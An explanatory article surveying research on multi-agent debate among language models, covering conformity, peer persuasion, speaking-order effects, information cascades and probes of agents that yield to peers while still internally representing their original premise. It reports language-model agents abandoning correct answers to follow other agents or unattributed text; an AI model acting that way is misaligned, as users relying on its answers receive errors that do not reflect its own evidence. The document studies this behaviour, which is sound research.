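# Influence, conformity and persuasion among language models in multi-agent debate and voting

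## How language models debate and vote

A language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, drawing each piece from probabilities learned from a large body of writing. Because the draw is partly random, one model can give different answers to the same question. A user who wants a single reliable answer can collect several and take the most frequent one. The user can also first let the models read one another's answers and revise their own, which researchers call multi-agent debate. An agent is one running instance of a language model that gives answers and may read those of others. Its peers are the other agents whose answers or reasoning it sees.

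The word "debate" is slightly misleading, because in most versions no agent has a side to defend and each may change its answer in every round. Groups that start with several answers often end with one. To explain why some answers persist and others are dropped, experimenters have studied the number of peers who agree, the order of speaking, the content of messages, the confidence and capability of the models, and how the group counts votes.

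### A debate among three agents

Suppose a user asks three agents which planet has the shortest day: (A) Earth, (B) Jupiter, (C) Saturn or (D) Neptune. The correct answer is Jupiter, which rotates once in just under ten hours.

In round 0 each agent gives its initial answer alone. Agent 1 chooses Jupiter and gives its rotation period. Agent 2 also chooses Jupiter but gives no reason. Agent 3 chooses Saturn, citing its rotation period of just over ten and a half hours. The software that runs the debate then copies the responses of Agents 1 and 2 into a new prompt for Agent 3, together with the question and a request for an updated answer. It does the same for the other two agents. In round 1 Agent 3 compares the two rotation periods and switches to Jupiter, while its peers repeat their answers.

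| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 0 | Jupiter, with a figure | Jupiter, no reason | Saturn, with a figure | Jupiter, 2 to 1 |
| Round 1 | Jupiter | Jupiter | Jupiter, citing Agent 1's figure | Jupiter, 3 to 0 |

The software could run further rounds. After the last round, it applies a decision rule, which turns the agents' final answers into one group answer. Here the rule is a majority vote, and the group answers Jupiter. Agent 3 made a beneficial adoption, which is a switch from a wrong answer to a peer's correct one, while a switch from a correct answer to a peer's wrong one is a harmful adoption. The debate made the group unanimous but did not change its answer, since a vote in round 0 would also have produced Jupiter.

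### The 2023 protocol and its critics

The procedure goes back to *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), a preprint by Yilun Du and four co-authors at MIT and Google DeepMind. In the conference version, Du, Li and colleagues (2024) mostly ran three copies of ChatGPT-3.5 through two rounds. They count the independent answers as the first round, so the agents exchanged answers only once. If the agents still disagreed, the majority answer became the final answer.

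On arithmetic expressions with six two-digit numbers, a single agent was right 67.0% of the time, a majority vote among agents that answered without seeing one another's responses was right 75.0% of the time, and debate was right 81.8% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the figures were 77.0%, 81.0% and 85.0%, although the stated margins of error for voting and debate overlap. Debate can also produce a correct answer that no agent gave at first, which a vote over the initial answers cannot do. Asked for 8+14×15+20−3×26, three agents first gave 236, −214 and 210, and after reading one another's responses all three gave the correct answer, 160.

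Agents sometimes need more than one exchange to adopt a peer's answer. In a problem about a chest of gems, one agent counted 225 and the other 595, the correct number. The mistaken agent adopted part of its peer's calculation and got 560, then reached 595 after another exchange. Du and colleagues described their agents as relatively "agreeable" and suspected that training on human feedback was the cause. However, they found it very difficult to persuade an agent to abandon a fact that many copies of the model had independently given.

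Later studies disagree about how much the exchange itself contributes. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) attributes most of the gain to the vote alone. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested 23 small open models and found that three agents debating for three rounds averaged 84.4% over four tasks, compared with 84.8% for a majority vote over nine independent answers from the same model. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) reported a result more favourable to debate, with Llama 3.1 70B scoring 70.0% with debate and 68.7% with voting when both used similar amounts of compute. However, the sample was 1,000 questions, so the gap is no larger than the standard error of either score.

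### Groups, turns and tasks

A group is homogeneous if all its agents are copies of one model, and mixed if it combines different models. Copies can disagree because their answers are generated with some randomness, but they often agree. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) put 4,900 multiple-choice questions to five copies of GPT-4o, at the setting that minimises randomness. The copies disagreed on 1,048 questions, so there was nothing for a debate to settle on the other 79%.

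In an early test of a mixed group, Du and colleagues had ChatGPT and Google's Bard debate 20 maths problems. Bard alone solved 11, ChatGPT alone solved 14, and the pair solved 17, but 20 problems are too few to establish much. Influence is also harder to explain in mixed groups. When all agents run on the same model, any difference in their influence must come from their position, messages, instructions or chance. In a mixed group, the models also differ in ability, style and how readily they revise their answers, and separating these effects takes additional controls.

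Terminology varies on this point. Choi and colleagues use "heterogeneous" for a group of Qwen2.5-7B agents whose instructions assign them different personas, such as a mathematician and a lawyer. These agents all run on one model, so the group is homogeneous.

The three agents in the planet example spoke simultaneously, each writing its new answer based on the previous round. In a sequential debate, agents take turns and see what earlier speakers have written. If Agent 3 had opened such a debate with Saturn, Agent 2, which had no reason of its own, might have repeated Saturn, and Agent 1 would have seen two peers agree before it answered. Researchers call it herding when an agent's answer follows earlier or visible answers instead of its own evidence. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) used a sequential format in which each turn replies to one particular earlier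 contribution. Two agents alternate turns, while with three a routing program decides who replies to whom.

Agents don't all have to see each other's output. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) represents the communication structure as a directed graph, in which each point is an agent and an arrow connects two agents when one's output is visible to the other. An agent whose output reaches nobody can still vote, but it cannot change a peer's answer. The review also names three common decision rules: majority vote, consensus (nobody objects to the proposed answer) and a judge, an agent that decides the outcome after hearing the others. Under majority vote, each of the three agents has one vote, whereas a judge that prefers Saturn could overrule them all.

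Experimenters mostly use questions with a correct answer, because they can then score each change of answer as beneficial or harmful. Many questions that people ask language models have no correct answer. Qian used 50 such questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions on political and social issues. When an agent changes its position on one of these questions, an observer can record which agents it moved towards, but not whether the new position is better.

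### Four meanings of prevailing

In the planet example, the answer "Jupiter" clearly prevailed. It is harder to say which agent prevailed, because the word can mean four different things, and an agent may have prevailed in one sense but not in another.

Agent 1 seems to have changed Agent 3's answer, since Agent 3 cited its figure, but Agent 3 might also have corrected itself on a second look. To rule this out, experimenters run a self-reflection control, in which the agent reconsiders its answer without seeing any peer's response. In a study by Hao and colleagues, GPT-4o agents changed 37% of their answers to disputed questions in this control. Simply comparing answers before and after a debate would have wrongly attributed all those changes to peers. Expressed agreement is not a reliable sign that an agent has changed its answer. In the opinion debates that Qian ran in 2026 with GPT-5.6,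 Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling models, between 71% and 96% of replies expressed strong agreement when the instructions asked for a friendly tone, compared with between 10% and 19% when they asked for a hostile one. Across all the debates, agents kept their initial option in more than nine out of ten comparisons.

An agent is on the winning side if its initial answer matches the group's final one, as it does for both Agent 1 and Agent 2. This is weaker than influencing the group. Suppose the experimenter repeats the debate but withholds Agent 2's message. Agent 3 still reads the rotation period from Agent 1 and still moves to Jupiter, so Agent 2 was on the winning side without having influenced anyone. In a plain vote, no agent can influence another because none reads anything from the others, but two of the three still win. An agent that is usually correct, or that usually shares the common view,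 will often be on the winning side, so a high rate of winning does not prove influence.

An agent's influence share is the weight its initial view has in the group's final view. The shares add up to one, so if one of three agents had a share of 0.7, the other two would have 0.3 between them. Researchers need many debates, or answers given as probabilities, to estimate the shares, because very different shares could produce the same unanimous vote. The shares are also relative, so an agent's share can grow merely because its peers have become easier to sway.

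Finally, an experimenter can change an agent's initial answer, rerun the debate and see whether the group's answer changes. If Agent 2 starts with an unexplained "Saturn", Agent 1 is outnumbered, but its figure may still persuade both peers, so that the group answers Jupiter as before. If Agent 1 starts with Saturn instead, only Agent 2 starts with Jupiter, without support, and the group will probably settle on Saturn. By this test, Agent 1 decided the outcome and Agent 2 did not. The result depends on the procedure, because in a plain vote on the initial answers, changing either agent's answer turns a two-to-one majority for Jupiter into one for Saturn. An agent can therefore affect the outcome through its vote alone, without changing any peer's answer. The swap test detects both kinds of influence, but each swap requires a new debate, or several if the answers vary from run to run.

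None of the four facts implies that the prevailing view is correct. Hao and colleagues compared GPT-4o agents that read their peers' reasoning with the same agents reconsidering alone. The exchange corrected 107 wrong majority answers but made 107 correct ones wrong. Accuracy was 77.35% either way, and reading peers' reasoning took 57% more tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Debate can also lower accuracy. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), agents built on the small model Ministral-3-8B solved 48.3% of a difficult set of maths problems when they corrected themselves in isolation, but 20.7% when they debated. A single agent solved 24.7% at the first attempt.

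### What the experimenters borrow from social psychology

Much of the vocabulary of this research comes from experiments on people. Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, seated one student among six to eight others and asked each in turn to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. He had instructed the others to agree on a wrong line in 12 of 18 trials. People judging alone erred less than 1% of the time, but the 123 subjects accepted the majority's wrong answer in 36.8% of these trials, though about a quarter of them never did. One opponent had little effect, two raised the error rate to 13.6% and three to 31.8%, and larger majorities added little more. When one other person answered truthfully, subjects made a quarter as many errors. In the same year, the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard distinguished two reasons for yielding. Informational influence means treating the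 judgments of others as evidence about the facts. Normative influence means conforming to what others expect, for instance to avoid ridicule, and it should be weaker when answers are anonymous. Both reasons appear in Asch's interviews, where some subjects had concluded that they were wrong and others had not wanted to spoil his results.

Experiments with language models imitate this separation by controlling what an agent sees. Adopting a peer's answer counts as conformity if the agent saw only which answers its peers hold, and as persuasion if the reasoning or presentation in a peer's message caused the change. Hao and colleagues draw the parallel to Deutsch and Gerard but treat their own categories as descriptions of observable responses. This caution is justified because the match is loose. Four peers choosing Jupiter is some evidence for Jupiter, so an agent that follows them may be responding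 to information alone. If Agent 3 had seen only its peers' two votes for Jupiter, its change of answer would have counted as conformity, whatever the reason for it.

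## How far peers change an agent's answer

A self-reflection control shows how often agents would have changed their answers without peers. Even when new text in the prompt made an agent switch from Saturn to Jupiter, the agent may have reacted to the word "Jupiter" rather than to the fact that two peers had chosen it. Several 2026 experiments try to separate these causes.

### Changes that need no peer

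Hao and colleagues ran each GPT-4o agent through three separate versions of round 1. They used MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with up to ten options, and kept the 1,040 questions on which the five copies of GPT-4o disagreed and the records were complete, giving 5,200 agent-question pairs. In the self-reflection version, the prompt contained the question, the agent's initial answer and a request to reconsider. The answers-only version added the four peers' answers under neutral labels such as "Agent 2", and the full-reasoning version also added their reasoning. No prompt mentioned a majority or the peers' reliability. All versions started from the same initial answer, so the researchers could compare how an agent responded to the same question with and without its peers' answers.

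Agents changed 37.0% of their answers in self-reflection, 46.9% when they saw their peers' answers, and 50.6% when they also saw the reasoning. The difference of about ten percentage points between the first two rates is a misleading measure of the effect of peers' answers, because agents did not change the same answers in both cases. Of the 2,436 answers that changed when agents saw only their peers' answers, 1,342 also changed in self-reflection, though not always to the same option.

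Hao and colleagues therefore count what they call strict conformity. A pair qualifies if the agent kept its initial answer in self-reflection, changed it in the answers-only version, and changed it to an answer that a peer had given in round 0. The rate is:

strict-conformity rate = qualifying pairs ÷ pairs that stayed the same in self-reflection

Excluding the 1,923 pairs that changed in self-reflection leaves 5,200 − 1,923 = 3,277 pairs. Of these, 960 (29.3%) qualified. Agent 3 in the planet example would qualify only if it repeated Saturn when it reconsidered alone and chose Jupiter when it saw its peers' votes.

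The figure could be too high or too low. An agent that changes its answer in four attempts out of ten will still pass a single self-reflection test 60% of the time. If it then changes its answer by chance in the answers-only version, the change counts as conformity whenever the new answer matches a peer's, which is likely among copies that make similar mistakes. The figure could be too low because the denominator leaves out all 1,923 unstable pairs, and peers may have determined some of those agents' final answers. The wording of the control also matters. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider.

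The baseline differs even more between models. The table gives the results for MMLU-Pro. The strict-conformity rates for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus are calculated from the counts that Hao and colleagues published.

| Model (five copies) | Disputed questions | Changed in self-reflection | Strict conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,040 | 37.0% | 29.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 141 | 11.9% | 21.9% |
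| Qwen3-Plus | 337 | 74.1% | 38.7% |

Qwen3-Plus changed fewer answers when it saw its peers' answers (47.8%) than when it reconsidered alone. Subtracting the solo rate from the rate with peers would give a negative peer influence, yet 169 pairs met the strict definition of influence. Hao and colleagues suggest that the model is very unstable when asked to reconsider, and that seeing other answers narrows its choices.

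### Corrections and new errors

Of GPT-4o's 960 cases of strict conformity, 349 were corrections, 295 were new errors, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Corrections and new errors were close in number partly because many mistaken agents had no correct peer to follow. This was true in 891 of the 1,811 stable cases that started wrong, whereas an agent with the correct answer to a disputed question always has at least one mistaken peer. In the 920 cases where a mistaken agent did have a correct peer, it adopted the correct answer 38% of the time, while agents that started correct adopted a wrong answer 20% of the time.

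That gap exists partly because correct agents usually had more peers who agreed with them. After adjusting for this, Hao and colleagues estimate beneficial adoption at 33% and harmful adoption at about 24%. GPT-4o was therefore somewhat more likely to follow a correct peer than a mistaken one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus also made at least as many corrections as new errors, but the counts are too small to establish a difference.

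Seeing the peers' reasoning did not improve accuracy further. It changed another 487 answers that agents had kept after self-reflection and after seeing the peers' answers. Of these changes, 146 were corrections, 166 were new errors and 175 replaced one wrong answer with another.

Individual accuracy on the disputed questions still rose, from 36.9% initially to 42.2% after reconsideration alone and 45.9% with full reasoning. Majority-vote accuracy rose from 76.2% to 77.35% after reconsideration alone. It was also 77.35% with full reasoning, which is possible because an extra correct answer changes a vote only if it tips the majority.

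Telling agents to be more independent can reduce beneficial changes of answer along with harmful ones. Hao and colleagues added an instruction not to change an answer merely because others had chosen differently. They applied it to the fifth of all pairs that a statistical model had rated most likely to adopt a peer's answer. Harmful adoption fell by 1.4 percentage points, beneficial adoption by 2.1 and switches between wrong answers by 5.5, with no detectable gain in accuracy. When the researchers used the answer key to pick agents that were initially correct and at high risk of yielding, the instruction raised accuracy in that group from 42.5% to 57.1%, but an answer key is not available outside an experiment.

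### The weight of numbers

In a natural debate, questions on which most agents agree tend to be easier, so agreement and difficulty are hard to separate. To vary agreement alone, Hao and colleagues made up the peers' answers. They chose 250 questions on which a GPT-4o agent had given a wrong answer and repeated it in self-reflection. They then showed the agent answers from four peers, without reasons. In the first condition, three peers gave the same wrong answer, which differed from the agent's, and the fourth gave yet another wrong answer. The second condition changed only the fourth peer's answer, to the correct one, and the remaining conditions had two and three correct peers.

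| Correct peers out of four | Agents that then answered correctly |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

The first correct peer raised accuracy by 8.4 points and the second by 47.2. Percentages near zero leave little room for change, so the steps are easier to compare using odds (the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one). The first correct peer multiplied the odds by about 2.7, the second by 9.7 and the third by 5.2.

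The first step is weak because it gives the correct answer one vote but leaves the leading wrong answer with all three of its own. Each later step adds a vote for the correct answer and takes one away from the wrong ones. Without reasons, the agent also cannot tell that the single correct peer is better informed than the other three, and if it treats all four as equally reliable, three votes outweigh one. Its own view doesn't help, since these agents had all settled on a different wrong answer. With two correct peers, the count no longer favoured a wrong answer, and 61% of agents chose the correct one. This suggests that GPT-4o could often recognise the correct answer once it appeared, but usually didn't choose it against a three-to-one majority.

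The composition of the group also predicted yielding in the natural debates. Hao and colleagues built models to predict which stable, initially correct agents would switch to a wrong answer. Given a random agent that switched and one that did not, a model using only the peers' votes ranked the one that switched higher 79% of the time. A model using the agent's confidence and other features unrelated to the votes did so 48% of the time, about the same as chance.

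Whether an agent changes its answer seems to depend on how many peers agree on one answer, not on how many peers there are. Groups of three to eleven GPT-4o agents had strict-conformity rates between 21% and 33% on GPQA-Diamond, with no steady trend by group size, since a larger group can add votes to every side. Models also conform more readily to a majority when they are uncertain, according to *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

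A larger unanimous group does not always have more effect. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) had scripted peers assert a wrong answer to questions that a model had just answered correctly. A single peer changed at most 10% of answers in any of four models. Gemma-4-E4B-it adopted the wrong answer in 25% of cases with three peers but in only 8% with five, though Ni and Zou give no margin of error for this result.

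### A single ally

In Asch's experiments, subjects made a quarter as many errors when one other person answered correctly as when nobody else did. Language models do not reliably show this effect. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports a test of twelve models, each facing seven peers. The average conformity rate was 13.3% when all seven peers opposed the correct answer and 14.1% when one of them gave it, a difference well within chance. Large models conformed slightly less with one correct peer, while some small and medium-sized models conformed more.

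In Hao and colleagues' debates, GPT-4o looks more like Asch's subjects. The table shows what share of the agents that started with the correct answer and kept it in self-reflection then switched to a peer's wrong answer.

| Peers who shared the agent's correct answer | Cases | Switched, answers only | Switched, full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 98 | 68.4% | 95.9% |
| 1 of 4 | 238 | 41.6% | 61.3% |
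| 2 of 4 | 362 | 22.4% | 24.9% |
| 3 of 4 | 768 | 6.3% | 6.5% |

An agent switched its answer much less often when one peer agreed with it than when none did. The ally may explain only part of this difference, because allies were not assigned at random, and a question that two of five copies answer correctly is probably easier than one that only one copy does. The tests also used groups of different sizes. An agent with one ally faced at most three opponents among four peers, but six among seven. Almost all correct agents with no ally gave up their answer when they read their peers' reasoning, the condition in which they did worst.

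A further experiment by Hao and colleagues shows that an agent's response to its peers depends heavily on its own initial answer. They took 14,055 cases in which GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus had each answered correctly alone, and showed both models three anonymous peers with the same wrong answer and one with the correct answer. GPT-4o kept the correct answer in 95% of cases and Qwen3-Plus in 97%. In the 250 cases where the agent started wrong, it had also seen one correct peer and three mistaken ones, but it ended up correct in only 14%. Some of the difference comes from the choice of questions, because the 14,055 cases include many on which the copies had never disagreed, while in the 250, the agent had confirmed its own mistake. Still, the 14% figure does not show that three peers can usually talk GPT-4o out of a correct answer.

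A lone correct agent can do better in a discussion. In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026) had groups of three agents, drawn from Qwen3 models and gpt-oss-20b, solve versions of the Wason selection task, in which players choose the cards that would test a logical rule. Members could speak, revise their answers and leave when they wished. When exactly one member started with the correct answer, all three finished with it in 54% of runs if the other two had started with the same wrong answer, and in 49% if they had started with different wrong answers. The figures for comparable human groups were about 48% and 21%, from only 40 and 56 groups.

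These lone members had advantages over the single correct peer in the constructed experiment. They faced two opponents instead of three, and they could explain and repeat their answer. Tak and colleagues found that a correct minority answer succeeded mainly when its holder repeated it early in the discussion. They also found that language models followed majorities more often than people did, and that an answer or card choice held by only one member often never came up.

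### Influence without a speaker

A self-reflection control removes both the peers and their answers, so it cannot show whether an agent responds to the peers themselves or to any text that contains an answer. Hu and Qu (2026) separated the two in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* by keeping the answer but removing the speaker.

The researchers tested six open models with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2 families, on seven sets of questions. Each model first chose an option. The researchers then inserted six lines asserting a wrong option, usually the one the model had rated the most likely alternative, and asked again. In one version, the lines named no speaker and read "The answer is B." In others, numbered people or a panel of expert professors made the same assertion. The models answered without any randomness, so any change of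 answer came from the inserted text.

| Text inserted before the second answer | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| Request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Six assertions of an option that did not exist | 15.2% |
| Six assertions of a wrong option, no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same, from numbered persons | 57.4% |
| The same, from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

Hu and Qu call the 66.5% the speaker-free floor. It barely changed (65.9%) when each line used different words, so exact repetition is not the cause. Attributing the lines to the expert panel raised the figure by 12.9 points, while attributing them to ordinary people lowered it by 9.1. Unattributed assertions of the correct answer also corrected 63.1% of initially wrong answers.

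Hu and Qu also report that at least 75.4% of correct answers were overturned when they hid the answer options from two of the models. Asking again without inserting any answer overturned almost half of the correct answers in that setting, so the inserted text added only 26.5 percentage points.

In another of their experiments, a wrong answer swayed two of the models more when it was unattributed than when it appeared as votes from speakers. One unattributed line made them abandon 91.6% of their correct answers, compared with 51.3% for the same answer from one named speaker. With six different speakers the rate rose to 62.7%, but it was still below the 74.7% for an unattributed line repeated six times.

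This complicates earlier measurements of conformity. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced BenchForm, a benchmark that places one model among six scripted peers and records how often it adopts their answer. The researchers ran each experiment three times, on models including the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They reported more conformity with larger majorities, but each additional peer also repeats the wrong answer in the prompt. The increase could come from the larger group or from the repetition, and measuring how much each contributes would require a control that repeats the answer without attributing it to speakers. Hao and colleagues' strict-conformity rate has the same weakness, because their control contains no peer answers.

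Hu and Qu tested small models that answered without writing out any reasoning, and the floor ranged from 42.0% for Gemma-2-9B to 91.8% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their results therefore do not show that two thirds of BenchForm's effect is an artefact, and researchers would have to measure the floor for each model and prompt before subtracting it. Peers may still influence an agent, because their answers reach it as text in a prompt, and text that would change the agent's answer without a name attached will probably do so with one. But the results undermine the comparison with Asch, because a model that reacts to "The answer is B" when no group is mentioned is not yielding to group pressure.

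Yielding also does not seem to come from training that makes models agreeable. Du and colleagues suspected in 2023 that training on human feedback had made their agents quick to agree. Kumarappan and Mujoo, in *Not Just RLHF*, tested this on base models, which have learned to predict text but have received no such training. Base models from four families abandoned correct answers in the same pattern as their trained counterparts, and the later training partly reduced the effect. Models switched from correct to incorrect answers in 44% to 98% of cases, depending on how the prompt presented the other answers and how strongly those answers agreed. Kumarappan and Mujoo traced the effect to a handful of middle layers by copying internal states from one run into another. This fits Hu and Qu's result, since a system that has learned only to continue text might well continue it with an answer already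 stated there.

### Yielding while keeping the premise

Some of Asch's subjects went along with the majority without believing it. Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) looked for the same behavior in language models in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, an early study that compared public and private answers. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo agents national personas and had groups of five debate survey questions on international relations. They also asked each agent for its opinion in private before and after the debate. Of the agents that began the debate alone against the other four, 46.5% gave their original opinion again in private afterwards, although on average 43% of their statements during the debate had differed from it.

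This apparent public yielding may instead be instability, since an unstable model can give different public and private answers without any pressure. Members of the majority of four who kept their opinion departed from it even more often during the debate, in 56% of their statements, which pressure from an opposing majority cannot explain. In addition, 15.6% of the private opinions after debates matched neither the agent's first opinion nor anything any agent had said.

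Ni and Zou examined the models' internal states. They used statements that require two steps, such as "The capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is". To complete this with "Madrid", a model has to work out that the country is Spain, which nobody in the experiment writes. Ni and Zou call this intermediate fact the bridge. After the agent had answered correctly alone, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, such as "Rome". If the agent then also answered "Rome", the researchers checked whether it had still worked out "Spain".

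A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. A technique called the Jacobian lens translates the numbers at a chosen layer into a ranking of all the tokens in the model's vocabulary. Because it accounts for how later layers change the numbers on average, it can detect words that the model is close to using but does not write. Ni and Zou applied the lens at the point where the agent begins its second answer. They recorded how often the bridge was among the top 100 tokens, out of at least 128,000, and subtracted the rate for an unrelated entity of the same kind. A score of 1 would mean that the bridge always appeared in the top 100 and the unrelated entity never did, while 0 would mean that both appeared equally often. They fixed the layers and predictions for each model before collecting the test data.

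The researchers then repeated the experiment with the agent's own earlier answer hidden from it. The scores in the table cover only agents that gave in.

| Model | Gave in, own answer visible | Bridge score | Gave in, own answer hidden | Bridge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
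| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

In three of the four models, agents that yielded to their peers still represented the premise of their original answer when they could see that answer. The same was true in all four models when the answer was hidden, so the agents cannot simply have read the premise back from their own earlier words. Hiding the answer also changed how often agents yielded. Qwen3.5-4B yielded to the same three peers on 89% of questions when its answer was hidden and 8% when it was visible, while Llama yielded less often when its answer was hidden. A debate's prompts can therefore change how much peers influence an agent, even when the peers and their messages stay the same.

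The result does not show that the agents privately disagreed, because an agent can represent "Spain" without believing that the answer is Madrid. Agents that gave no answer before seeing the peers' answers also represented the bridge, which suggests that the model works it out from the question. Agents that gave in also tended to represent the country behind the peers' answer, so the lens does not pick out just one hidden opinion.

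A low score is even harder to interpret. In one control, a coordinator ordered the agents to state a particular wrong answer whatever they believed. They complied almost every time, and three of the four models scored between 0.00 and 0.04, even though the order gave them no reason to change their view of the facts. Llama's score of 0.03 under peer pressure therefore doesn't prove that it came to believe its peers' answer.

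Ni and Zou also tested whether the retained premise could still affect the answer. They pushed the activations of yielding agents in the direction the lens associates with the bridge. At the most effective strength, the original answer became the most likely continuation in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they pushed toward an unrelated entity. The push had no effect in Gemma or Llama. In the two Qwen models at least, some yielding agents still had what they needed to reach their original answer. Ni and Zou chose the strength after seeing the results, so these percentages are probably somewhat too high.

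Scripted peers that repeat one sentence are an artificial form of pressure, so Ni and Zou also let three copies of each model debate freely. Only Llama produced enough cases to analyze, with 29 agents that switched from a correct answer to a peer's wrong one. These agents still represented their original bridge, with a score of 0.20. Ni and Zou then counted the lens's top-ranked candidate answer for each agent as a hidden vote. In all four models, the most common hidden vote in the first round after the initial answers was correct no more often than the most common stated answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, the hidden vote was correct on 71% of questions and the stated answer on 76%.

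## Speaking order and herding toward early answers

In most of the experiments so far, an agent saw all at once the answers its peers had given independently. In a sequential discussion, each speaker has already read the earlier answers, so five matching answers may contain much less evidence than five independent ones. Economists analysed this problem decades before language models existed, and found that two early answers can determine the outcome however many speakers follow.

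### The cascade model

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) independently analysed people who decide one after another and can see earlier choices. Copying is rational in this situation because the earlier people may know something useful. Bikhchandani and colleagues use the term "informational cascade" for cases where a person's choice no longer depends on their own information.

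Suppose agents choose one after another between Jupiter and Saturn, which are equally likely to be correct at the start. Each has one private piece of evidence, which points to the correct planet with probability 0.7, independently of the others. Each sees all earlier answers but not the evidence behind them. If the evidence is balanced, an agent follows its own piece.

Agent 1 has only its own evidence, so its answer reveals that evidence to everyone. If Agent 2's evidence agrees with that answer, Agent 2 repeats it. If the evidence disagrees, the two pieces cancel out and Agent 2 follows its own, so its answer also reveals its evidence. Suppose both chose Saturn and Agent 3's evidence points to Jupiter. With two equally reliable pieces of evidence for Saturn and one for Jupiter, the odds are 7 to 3 in favour of Saturn. Agent 3 therefore chooses Saturn whatever its own evidence is. Agent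 4 takes this into account, so Agent 3's answer gives it no new information. Agent 4 and every later agent are then in the same position as Agent 3 was.

If Agents 1 and 2 disagree, their answers cancel out, and Agents 3 and 4 start again as a new pair. Both members of a pair are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In the remaining 42% of cases they split, which only postpones the cascade. Hence:

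probability of a wrong cascade = 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.49) ≈ 0.155

Adding more agents does not reduce this error rate, because the later ones add no evidence. A majority vote among five agents that answered alone would be wrong about as often (16.3%), but with 25 such agents the error rate would fall below 2%.

The figure depends on how agents break ties. In the version by Bikhchandani and colleagues, an undecided agent tosses a coin, so Agent 2 sometimes repeats a mistaken answer against its own evidence. With this rule, their formula gives a wrong cascade about 24.7% of the time. *How fragile are information cascades?* (2017) describes a classroom game closer to the version above. Students draw balls from an urn and guess its majority colour aloud, and the third student can infer both earlier draws.

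Cascades are also easy to break. Even if hundreds of agents have answered Saturn, their agreement rests on a lead of two pieces of evidence, which a better-informed agent or a newly published fact could outweigh. If agents could see one another's evidence, enough contrary evidence would also change the group's answer. Multi-agent debate falls between seeing only answers and seeing all the evidence, because agents usually give reasons, but an agent that has followed its peers may just repeat theirs.

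*Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) proves that language-model agents will herd if they update their beliefs by the rules of probability and their shared belief becomes strong enough. Experiments are needed to determine whether actual language models behave this way.

### What an agent may be following

In a cascade, the first speaker's answer is often also the most common answer and the most recent one in the prompt. An agent could copy it for any of these reasons and look as if it were weighing evidence. The three answers differ if four peers say Saturn, Jupiter, Jupiter and Neptune, in that order. An agent that follows the first speaker then chooses Saturn, one that follows the most common answer chooses Jupiter, and one that follows the most recent answer chooses Neptune. Researchers have called all three behaviors "herding", although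 a designer would need a different remedy for each.

### When the first speaker prevails

In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) separated the effect of speaking first from that of the initial majority. Three agents took turns for four rounds, each reading everything said so far, and the majority of their final answers became the group's answer. Two agents ran on the same weaker model and the third on a stronger one. The researchers formed ten such pairings from seven Gemini, GPT, Llama and Mistral models. Each group debated 798 multiple-choice questions twice, once with the stronger agent speaking first and once with it last.

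The researchers also recorded each model's answer when it worked alone. To see which answer prevailed, they used the roughly 45% of questions on which the two models disagreed and the group adopted one of their answers.

| | Strong agent first | Strong agent last |
|---|---|---|
| Group adopted the strong model's answer | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| Group accuracy, all questions | 68.8% | 66.4% |

Two of the three agents ran the weaker model in both orders, so the initial majority cannot explain the 21-point difference. Speaking last put the strong agent in the position of Agent 3 in the cascade model, with two earlier answers often against it. The group still adopted the strong agent's answer more often than not, which would not happen in a strict cascade among equally informed agents. A better-informed agent has good reason to keep its answer, and speaking last was indeed less of a disadvantage when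 the gap in ability was larger.

Accuracy changed by only 2.3 points because speaking order affected the outcome on about one question in ten, and on some of those the weaker model was right or both were wrong. Part of the first speaker's advantage seems to come from later speakers going along with it. When Xu and colleagues instructed the strong agent to be less agreeable, it won 9.6 points more often when speaking last, and group accuracy rose by 1.6 points.

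The advantage also appears when there is no majority to follow. In the two-sided debates of *Beyond Inefficiency* (2026), the agent that spoke first won significantly more than half the time, regardless of which model it ran on or which side it argued.

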